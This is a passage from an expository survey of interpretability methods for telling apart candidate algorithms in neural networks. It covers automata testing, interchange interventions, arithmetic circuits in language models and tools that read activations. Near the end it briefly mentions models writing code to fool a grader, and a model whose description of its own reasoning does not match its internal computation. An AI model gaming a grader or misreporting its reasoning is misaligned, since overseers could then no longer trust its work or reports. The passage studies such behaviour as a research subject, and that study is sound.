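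The first two states have the same output, so checking whether the account is open does not separate them. One more failed login does, because it locks the account in one case but not the other. The input f is therefore a distinguishing sequence for these two states, though some automata need much longer sequences.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem relates such sequences to the number of states an automaton needs. Two input histories are equivalent if every continuation produces the same outputs after both. A finite automaton can produce a given behaviour only if the histories fall into a finite number of equivalent groups, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. There are three groups in this example. Because the groups depend only on outputs, complete knowledge of the behaviour determines the smallest machine, but not which machine somebody built. A programmer might have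 used separate states for accounts that have never had a failed login and accounts whose count has gone back to zero, which would give a four-state machine with the same outputs as the three-state one.

In practice nobody has complete knowledge of the behaviour. In 1956 Edward Moore proved, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, that for any finite experiment on a sequential machine, some other machine would have given the same results but behaves differently afterwards. For instance, a faulty lock might follow the table for 1,000 events and then open.

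That lock needs extra states to count the events, so a limit on the number of states changes what tests can establish. If two automata with m and n states behave differently, they give different outputs after some sequence of at most m + n − 2 inputs. An experimenter who knows that the account system has at most three states therefore needs sequences of no more than four events. There are 16 sequences of four successes and failures, and every shorter sequence is the beginning of one of them. The experimenter resets the system before each sequence and records the output after every event. If all the outputs match the table, they will also match it for every longer sequence. In this case the test also identifies the machine, apart from the names of its states, because the outputs in the table require all three states.

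The number of test sequences this method needs rises quickly with the limit on the number of states. It needs 2,048 sequences for a limit of ten states and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for a limit of 100. A language model that reads a limited amount of text is also finite in principle, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 tokens, so the limit is of no practical use.

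### Testing language models against a known automaton

Distinguishing sequences can still show that a language model does not behave like a particular automaton. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used them to test whether models trained on sequences, such as game moves, behave as if they track the underlying situation.

Researchers had often tested models by checking whether the next token was valid. Vafa and colleagues show that this test can reveal little, using a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a valid move whenever no column is full, which is true of more than 99% of states when the board has 1,000 rows. In one of their examples, two different boards allow the same next moves. The shortest sequence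 that is valid from one board but not the other has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish the boards.

They therefore compare longer continuations, in two ways:

- **Compression:** if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if two sequences lead to different states, the model should accept the continuations that are valid after only one of them, and reject them after the other.

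The distinction test uses the shortest continuations that actually separate two states. Recall is the share of these that the model also treats as separating the states, and precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that are correct. If 10 continuations separate two states, and the model treats 8 continuations as separating them and is correct about 4, its recall is 40% and its precision is 50%. The random Connect-4 player has a recall of zero.

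Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, but they did badly on the new measures. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' outputs, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning also broke down when detours forced them off their chosen path.

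A compression error is strong evidence that a model does not reduce the sequence so far to the current state and choose its output from that state alone, because such a procedure would treat two sequences that lead to the same state alike. Noise in choosing the output would not affect the result, because the test compares the model's probabilities rather than a sample of its answers. The test requires a threshold, since a language model gives every token some probability and the researchers have to decide how much counts as accepting it. Vafa and colleagues repeated their tests with different thresholds.

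Passing these tests would be weaker evidence than failing them. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the automaton as accepting exactly the valid sequences. This definition concerns the function the model computes, not how it computes it. A model with a perfect score could have one internal state for each intersection, several, or some other arrangement.

A 2026 experiment looked for the states of an automaton inside Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The model read about 4,000 simulated sessions of a login system that locks after three failures. A probe identified the current state from the model's activations 88.6% of the time. Where the state depended on the order of events, the probe was right 80.8% of the time, while no method that ignores order could exceed 60.4%. But in those cases it could hardly distinguish "two failures" from "locked"; its accuracy was 50.8% when those were the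 only options.

The model may not have counted the failures, or it may have stored the count in a form that the probe could not read. Another login attempt is allowed after two failures and forbidden after three, so using it as a distinguishing sequence would help to decide between these explanations. The experiment did not include that output test. If the model reliably predicted when the attempt was allowed, the count would have to be somewhere in its activations, even if the probe did not find it.

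### Recovering a network's weights from its outputs

In contrast to mimicry, the complete function from inputs to outputs can sometimes determine all of a network's weights, apart from a few symmetries. Charles Fefferman proved this in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994) for generic networks of a known architecture whose units apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. "Generic" excludes special cases such as two units with identical incoming weights, where the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) belongs to the same line of work.

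A small network with output 2 tanh(3x) − tanh(x), where each term comes from one unit, illustrates the symmetries. Swapping the units leaves the output unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of a unit's input and output weights, because 2 tanh(3x) = −2 tanh(−3x). No other change to the weights leaves the whole curve the same.

*Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) presents a method for estimating a network's weights from examples of its inputs and outputs. How precisely the method can recover a unit's weights depends on the symmetries of the unit's activation function. It can recover units with an asymmetric function completely, and units with an odd function such as tanh up to a sign. It can recover units that output max(0, x), which are very common, up to a scale factor, because 2 × max(0, 3x) equals 6 × max(0, x).

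These results do not contradict the mimicry arguments, because they apply only to networks of the same known architecture, which excludes Block's table and Anderson's alternative models. The results also require far more information than a language model's text provides.

First, they assume that the experimenter knows the output for every real-valued input, while users of a language model can enter only whole tokens. Second, the outputs have to be exact. Consider these two small networks:

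- 5 tanh(1.1x) − 5 tanh(0.9x)
- 50 tanh(1.01x) − 50 tanh(0.99x)

Their outgoing weights differ by a factor of ten, but their outputs always differ by less than 0.004, so slight noise or rounding would hide the difference. If the output is a sampled word, the experimenter has to estimate its probability by sampling repeatedly. For a word with a probability near 50%, it takes about 250,000 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.001. Reading the logits directly would avoid this sampling, but the experimenter would still have them only for the inputs tested. *Expand-and-Cluster* does not establish how many inputs are enough, even for the networks it studies.

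Recovering the weights would not identify the algorithm either. An outsider who recovered them would still have to work out what they do, like anyone who downloads an open model. Internal analysis may then produce more than one explanation that fits.

### What robust behaviour implies about an agent's model of the world

Other theorems about internal knowledge do not assume any architecture. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a sufficiently large set of changes to that environment. A causal model here specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities.

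The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for carrying an umbrella and 5 for getting wet, so carrying it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 20%. An experimenter tells the agent that a machine will make it rain on a share q of days, and raises q until the agent starts carrying the umbrella. If this happens at q = 10%, the agent's behaviour implies that the natural chance of rain r is about 11%, since 0.1 + 0.9r = 0.2. With enough interventions of this kind, the experimenter can find the influences between variables as well as their probabilities.

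The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to know about each change and respond to it nearly optimally. The best decision also has to vary with the changes, because if an agent should always carry an umbrella, its carrying one reveals nothing about the weather. The main theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its performance, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain.

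*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many multi-step goals. For example, an experimenter can let an agent choose between two goals: making an action succeed at most r times in 100 attempts, or more than r times. If the action works 30% of the time, a competent agent should switch goals when r is near 30. The paper also shows that the result fails for myopic agents, which consider only the immediate outcome and can act optimally without having learned how likely each outcome is. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) looks for more theorems of this type, about robust decisions under uncertainty.

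In these theorems, an agent has learned a model if someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. The theorems don't establish that any part of the agent stores the model or uses it to decide. A table listing the right choice for every change or goal would meet the conditions, so these results don't rule out Block's machine either.

The theorems are also compatible with the taxi models' failures, because they apply only to agents that still do well after changes such as detours. Accuracy under many different changes is therefore stronger evidence that a network has an accurate model of its environment than accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is weak evidence.

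### How many trials a claim needs

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single number to describe whether a claim about a network's mechanism can be established and how much testing that takes. The mechanism is the rule by which the network's state produces its next state. An experimenter chooses trials one after another and may stop at any time to assert the claim, but the probability of asserting it if it is false must be at most α.

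The number is D*, the information distance from the true mechanism to the nearest one that would make the claim false:

D* = max over w of the smallest value, over all falsifying mechanisms, of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ, P′ₐ)

Here wₐ is the share of trials that are of type a, Pₐ gives the probabilities of their results under the true mechanism, and P′ₐ gives them under the falsifying mechanism. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount that one result adds to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true mechanism. D* is the evidence per trial against the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to exclude, when the experimenter divides the trials among types optimally.

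He and colleagues prove that an experimenter needs at least log(1/α) / D* trials on average to be certain of eventually asserting a claim that is true. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, that minimum is about 30 trials. If the experimenter could run only ten, the chance of establishing the claim would be at most 57%. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough, because some mechanism that makes the claim false produces exactly the same results.

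The bound also depends strongly on the allowed lapse rate. In the earlier example, a network gets 60% of its sums right, and the claim is that it does not use an exact carrying procedure. If that procedure can lapse on at most 2% of sums, the nearest falsifying mechanism is right 98% of the time, D* is 0.90, and the minimum is between three and four trials. If it can lapse on up to 30% of sums, D* falls to 0.023 and the minimum rises to about 133 trials. If it can lapse on up to 40%, D* is zero, and accuracy on these sums cannot establish the claim.

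It is harder to establish from outputs a positive claim such as "this network uses the exact procedure". A mimic produces the same results by a different procedure, so D* is zero unless the experimenter has other grounds for excluding every mimic. In the three-state account system, the limit on the number of states ruled out every mimic, but nobody can list all the mechanisms an experimenter would have to exclude for a language model.

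He and colleagues built two small networks whose outputs give no evidence of which network produced them. One is a recurrent network, in which information can travel in loops. Each of its four units computes, with some chance of error, whether an odd number of the other three are active. The other is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time. In both, the experimenter sets the first unit and reads the output two steps later.

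At the reported error rates, the recurrent network and the chain reproduce the input equally often. In the recurrent network, the contributions of the other three units cancel out over two steps, so the output would equal the input if there were no errors. With errors, it does so 57.8% of the time. The chain's two copying steps, each correct 69.7% of the time, also reproduce the input 57.8% of the time. For an experiment that only sets this input and reads this output, D* is zero for the claim that the network is recurrent.

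Recording a single unit between input and output distinguishes the networks. If the recurrent network is the true one, the expected odds in its favour reach 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, even if the recording is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

The outputs match only at this delay. He and colleagues prove that for any recurrent network and any one delay the experimenter chooses, there is a network without loops whose outputs match at that delay, but a different delay or another recording can separate the two. The example therefore shows that one particular output test can be useless however often it is repeated, but not that every possible output test would be.

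Equal accuracy is a weaker kind of match. He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. They counted a group of units as carrying the answer if replacing its activations changed the output as intended more than 90% of the time. The smallest such group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The accuracies could not have revealed this difference, but the networks' probabilities might have, as they did for modular addition.

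Recording some of the internals is not always enough either. When He and colleagues left one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded, networks that differed only in how reliably that unit worked produced identical recordings over one step. Integrated information, the measure they were trying to determine, could then be anything from 0 to 1.13 bits, where the maximum for a network of that size is 1.21. In networks with several hidden units, some mechanisms remained indistinguishable even with longer recordings, but setting one hidden unit directly separated them.

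## Testing the surviving candidates inside the network

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers from 1 to 10 and never makes a mistake. One candidate algorithm computes (x + y) + z, and another computes x + (y + z). No output test can separate them, because they give the same answer to all 1,000 inputs. They differ only in the intermediate sum, which is x + y in the first and y + z in the second, so an experimenter has to look for that sum in the activations.

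### Interchange interventions

The experimenter first writes each candidate as a causal model. The first candidate has one intermediate variable, p = x + y, and outputs p + z. The second has p = y + z and outputs x + p.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) requires a causal model to give the correct answer when nobody intervenes on it. This works for a network that makes no errors, but it would exclude any candidate that predicts mistakes, such as one-digit lookahead. For an imperfect network, a better requirement is that the causal model reproduces the network's own answers, including the wrong ones.

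Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use three-number addition to explain how an interchange intervention tests such a model:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, such as (2, 4, 7).
2. Run it on the base input again, but replace the activations at one location with those from the source run.
3. Make the matching change in the causal model, by giving p the value it has for the source input.
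4. Compare the two outputs.

For these inputs, the first candidate predicts (2 + 4) + 3 = 9 and the second predicts 1 + (4 + 7) = 12. The next table gives the network's output for each kind of information the replaced activations might encode.

| Replaced activations carry | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| x | 7 |
| y | 8 |
| x + y | 9 |
| z | 10 |
| x + z | 11 |
| y + z | 12 |
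| x + y + z | 13 |

All eight outputs differ because the numbers in the source exceed those in the base by 1, 2 and 4. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), where every number rises by 3, so both candidates predict 12. Experimenters therefore need pairs of inputs for which the candidates predict different outputs. These are easy to find, because the two candidates agree on only 6.7% of pairs when the numbers are random.

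Activations that hold x and y separately would also give an output of 9, so that output does not by itself show that the network has added them. The experimenter also has to try replacing x alone. If replacing x alone no longer works anywhere in a layer, but replacing x + y works, the network has added the two numbers by that layer. An output of 13 gives no information about the network's steps, because replacing everything the output depends on would give 13 in any network.

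In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran this experiment on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they had trained to add three numbers perfectly. In each layer, they searched for a part of the activations that, when replaced, had the effect a causal model predicted. They scored each causal model by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of replacements after which the network and the causal model give the same output.

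Up to layer 4, x, y and z could be replaced separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, x + y fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. But even x + y did not fit fully in these layers, where only the trivial model, which replaces the total, had perfect accuracy.

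The results therefore favour (x + y) + z over x + (y + z) but don't establish that the network computes the sum that way. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network computes different quantities for different inputs, so they combine several causal models, each covering some of the inputs. Assigning more inputs to the trivial model can always make a combination more accurate, so they report both its accuracy and how many inputs it explains.

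Geiger and colleagues also studied a harder task, judging inferences between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". Their causal model compares matching phrases, such as the two objects, and combines the results. It partly matched a BERT network that got 88% of the test items right. An older type of network, which got 46% right, showed none of this model's structure.

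### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Three-number addition has few plausible candidate algorithms. For arithmetic in general, researchers often start by examining the network and work towards an algorithm from there. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues took this approach in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =", where each number, including the answer, is a single token.

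The researchers first looked for a circuit, a small set of network parts that is enough to do the task. To measure a part's importance, they replaced its activations with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed. This resembles an interchange intervention, but without a causal model to predict the new output. They found that a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLP layers, which process each position separately, then produced the answer.

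The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96. To calculate it, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation over arithmetic problems, then divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit. They rescaled the result so that the whole model scores 1 and a model with every part replaced by its average scores 0.

A circuit can have high faithfulness on a problem it gets wrong, so a faithfulness of 0.96 does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of problems right. Suppose the score with every part averaged out is 0.5 before rescaling. If the circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 20 and a wrong answer a logit of 20.4, it answers incorrectly, but its faithfulness on that problem is 0.96.

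Within the circuit, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the 16 later MLP layers were enough for high faithfulness, for a total of about 3,200 per operation. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties of a single number, such as whether it is even. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest.

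A program classified each neuron by comparing the problems that activated it most with the problems that fit a listed pattern. If the overlap exceeded 60%, the neuron counted as an example of that heuristic. The program classified 91% of the neurons this way, so most of them roughly fit a pattern that people can describe. This figure doesn't measure how much those patterns contribute to the answers.

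Two ablation experiments, in which the researchers switched neurons off, address that question:

- **By heuristic.** Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy more on problems that fit its pattern than on others. On the problems that fit, the average loss was 29 of the original 95 percentage points.
- **By problem.** For each problem, the researchers switched off neurons from the heuristics that should apply to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off equally many neurons from other heuristics.

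These results are good evidence that the neurons do what their labels suggest, but weaker evidence for the wider conclusion that the models use no robust algorithm. A neuron for "the result is between 150 and 159" and another for "the result ends in 8" are each unreliable alone, but together they identify 158 exactly. A sufficiently complete collection of such neurons would be an exact procedure, so the wider conclusion depends on where the collection fails.

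Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more associated neurons on average, contrary to their initial suspicion that too few heuristics applied to those problems. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly larger for the problems the model got right. They conclude that the heuristics exist but sometimes support the correct answer too weakly.

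That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the model gets a problem wrong only if a wrong answer gets more support than the correct one. The description "bag of heuristics" doesn't predict which wrong answer that will be, but an experimenter can get a prediction from the list of neurons by adding up their contributions to every possible answer and taking the highest total. On problems the model gets wrong, the prediction should match the model's wrong answer. The failure analysis does not test this, because it measures support only for the correct answer.

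### Studying only correct answers

Nikankin and colleagues found the circuit using only problems that the models answered correctly, to reduce noise and exclude parts that do not contribute to correct answers. This is common practice because replacing activations shows which parts of a network raise the probability of the correct answer, and the results are hard to interpret if that probability was low to begin with. A wrong answer may also come from misreading the prompt, which has nothing to do with arithmetic.

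But this filter removes errors, which are the main evidence for distinguishing candidate algorithms. It also changes the mix of procedures under study. In the earlier example, the network uses an exact procedure on a fifth of its sums and guesses the carry on the rest. The exact procedure accounts for about 33% of its correct answers, while 99% of its errors come from guessing. A researcher who studies only the correct answers will therefore overestimate how often the network uses the exact procedure and discard the inputs that best reveal the guessing.

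Researchers could keep the filter when finding a circuit, then test the circuit on the errors. A circuit that includes everything relevant should produce the same wrong answers as the whole network. Replacing activations in a failed run with those from a similar successful run could then show where the computation goes wrong. If the network answers 147 + 255 with 302, for example, researchers could replace the activations thought to hold the carry and check whether the answer becomes 402.

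### Two other accounts of addition

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies three models of similar size on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The paper proposes a single algorithm in place of the many heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues had proposed after studying the first two models.

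"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" argues that a model represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together these form a kind of helix. The paper argues that the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, as in the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle of 10 are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180° and gives a last digit of 5. On the circle of 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342° and give 95. The position on the line distinguishes 95 from 195.

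To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activations in GPT-J with those that the fitted helix predicts. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses something close to the helix. But as in the heuristics study, the tests covered only problems that the model answered correctly.

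The evidence for the Clock is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for a + b in the later layers, but they could not isolate the step that creates it. The Pizza algorithm also produces the angle of the sum, so finding that angle does not show which algorithm the model uses. The helix for a + b also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified algorithm.

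The study also examines the model's wrong answers, which many internal studies do not. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A lost carry would explain an answer that is 10 too low, but only if the units digits sum to 10 or more. Such sums were not significantly more common among these errors than among the other errors.

The non-significant difference counts strongly against lost carries causing all of the more than 400 errors, but it cannot rule out a small contribution. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the step that turns the helix into an answer. Numbers that differ by 10 share a position on three of the four circles, so they are easy to confuse. This explanation would also fit the digit-wise errors that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3.

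Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a third account, based on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. To add 36 and 59, the model works along two paths at once. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of single-digit sums to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

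The table was also tested with an intervention on a citation where the model has to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Replacing the activity for "6 plus 9" with that for "9 plus 9" changed the model's answer from 1995 to 1998, as the account predicts.

### Output patterns that would separate the accounts

Errors of exactly 10 fit all three accounts. On the helix, 85 and 95 are close together. In the two-path account, a rough estimate of 89 combined with a last digit of 5 gives 85. In a bag of heuristics, every neuron that responds to a final 5 supports 85 as much as 95. The accounts differ more in which problems should go wrong together:

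- **Helix.** If the fault lies in reading out the answer, only the total should matter. The model should make the same errors on 36 + 59 as on 48 + 47.
- **Two paths.** If an entry in the table is wrong, the last digit should be wrong for every problem with that pair of final digits, such as 36 + 59 and 26 + 39.
- **Bag of heuristics.** A neuron may fail to respond to a few of the problems that fit its pattern, so one problem can go wrong while similar ones do not. The list of neurons should predict which one.

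These predictions assume particular faults, but each account is also compatible with others. For example, the model could also distort the helix while combining the two numbers, and the errors would then depend on more than the total. The comparison would be informative only if researchers specified the faults in advance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's error analysis compares two possible faults within their own account, so it does not distinguish between the three accounts. GPT-J would be a good model for a direct comparison because two of the accounts already cover it and it makes about 1,950 errors on the 10,000 sums. Of those sums, 96 have the answer 95, which is enough to check whether errors depend on the total alone.

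The accounts may also be less opposed than they seem. A neuron that responds to even numbers is a heuristic in one account and a reading of the circle of 2 in another. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with the same four periods, and replacing the real values with the fitted ones preserved roughly 75% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues consider such periodic features only part of a broader mechanism. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the neurons form one coordinated structure. An experimenter could test this by changing the angle on one circle and checking whether all the related neurons respond accordingly.

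### When no textbook candidate fits

Internal tests sometimes confirm what outputs suggested, as they did for permutation tracking, but they can also leave no viable candidate. When Eberle and colleagues compared the layers of Llama-3.1-8B with search algorithms on the connected-rooms task, neither breadth-first nor depth-first search came close to matching them. The result was similar for the 70-billion-parameter version.

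Other measurements from the smaller model suggest why. From layer 4 on, the similarities between the rooms' activations changed smoothly, without the jumps that separate search steps might produce. The last token, where the model produces its answer, attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of the 32 layers, and more to rooms on the wrong path in only three. Attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and attention to the correct response rose at around layer 19. *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the model seems to shift gradually towards the correct path rather than search step by step.

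"Shifts gradually towards the correct path" is a description of the activations, not yet a candidate algorithm, because it does not predict which mazes the model will get wrong. To continue, the experimenter has to return to the candidate list:

1. **Check the mapping before dropping the old candidates.** A search spread differently over the layers could still survive, and Eberle and colleagues did not replace any activations to test for one.
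2. **Turn the internal findings into new procedures.** Their map was a tree, in which only one route leads back from any room to the start. A model could therefore trace the route back from the goal with two look-ups and no search at all. Another candidate is a cruder rule that accepts a path if the text mentions its rooms close together.
3. **Find inputs on which the new candidates disagree.** Adding dead ends near the start makes forward search harder but leaves tracing back unaffected. Adding several entrances to the goal does the reverse. Shuffling the sentences would expose a rule based on closeness in the text.
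4. **Test the survivors on new maps,** since a candidate that someone wrote to fit one map will naturally fit that map.

Eberle and colleagues list other possibilities, including amortised inference, in which a model has compressed frequently used reasoning into its weights instead of working through each problem from scratch. Testing this in the same way would require specifying which maps the compressed routine handles badly.

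### Several explanations of one network

More than one candidate may pass every internal test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to enumerate the possible explanations. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A network can compute XOR in several ways. One procedure checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms, and both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Each algorithm also fitted in several places in the network.

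Starting from circuits did not help, because many parts of the network each computed exclusive or perfectly by themselves, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations of what its units represent.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Only the first kind of conflict is a problem for identifying the algorithm, because it means that even perfect accuracy on interchange interventions does not single out one candidate.

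It is unclear how far this extends to larger networks. Exclusive or has four possible inputs, so there are only 12 ways to choose one as the base and a different one as the source, and each replacement has two possible outputs. Three-number addition has 999,000 such pairs and 28 possible outputs, so a wrong candidate has many more chances to fail. But a larger network also has many more places to find a match.

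Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network, which means giving up on identifying a single algorithm. They could also adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then compare the variants' activations. If the networks share an algorithm, a variant of one should be about as similar to the other network as to the network it was made from.

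They checked the method on six hand-built solutions to one task, deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four solutions sort the list and two count its elements. All 600 variants of these solutions were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could hardly distinguish the six solutions, but the method could. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting solutions.

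An experimenter could use this to test a surviving candidate by building a network known to run it and comparing that network with the trained one. A high score would be useful evidence for the candidate, but a low score would be harder to interpret, because the trained network might run the same algorithm on differently organised activations.

### Predicting behaviour with internal tools

One way to judge an explanation of a network's internals is to test whether it helps someone predict what the network will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested three tools that read activations this way.

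The researchers first collected unexpected behaviours and tested their causes with counterfactual inputs. For example, they asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30 responses.

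Claude Opus 4.8 then had to estimate the probability that a proposed change to a prompt would alter a behaviour. A change counted as effective if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it shifted it by at most 15. In one condition, Opus saw only the transcript. In the others, it could also make up to five calls to one tool:

- An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations.
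- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features with short descriptions.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models under study. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools improved some answers, but misleading or incomplete readings cancelled out the gains. Their outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were often visible in the transcript anyway, and the outputs rarely connected the two. Among the changes that altered a behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

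Predicting a network's behaviour is a different aim from identifying its algorithm. Someone who knew that a network computes (x + y) + z would predict its outputs no better than someone who believed it computes x + (y + z). A tool for examining the network's internals could determine which it computes without improving scores on a prediction test. A person can also predict that renaming the parameters will help Gemma without knowing how the model processes the names. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not about internal computation.

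The study also excluded interchange interventions. The tools could only read activations, because a predictor that could change the prompt or the activations might run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The negative result is therefore not evidence against the methods that Geiger or Pîslar used.

The result does matter for candidates that differ in their outputs. If a tool had revealed that Gemma relies on parameter names and does not trace the arithmetic, Opus should have been better at predicting the effect of renaming the parameters. The natural-language autoencoder's reading did help on this example, but such readings brought no overall benefit across all the behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and that the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. Until someone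 shows this, they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' readings as suggestive and, where possible, checking them by changing the prompt or the activations.
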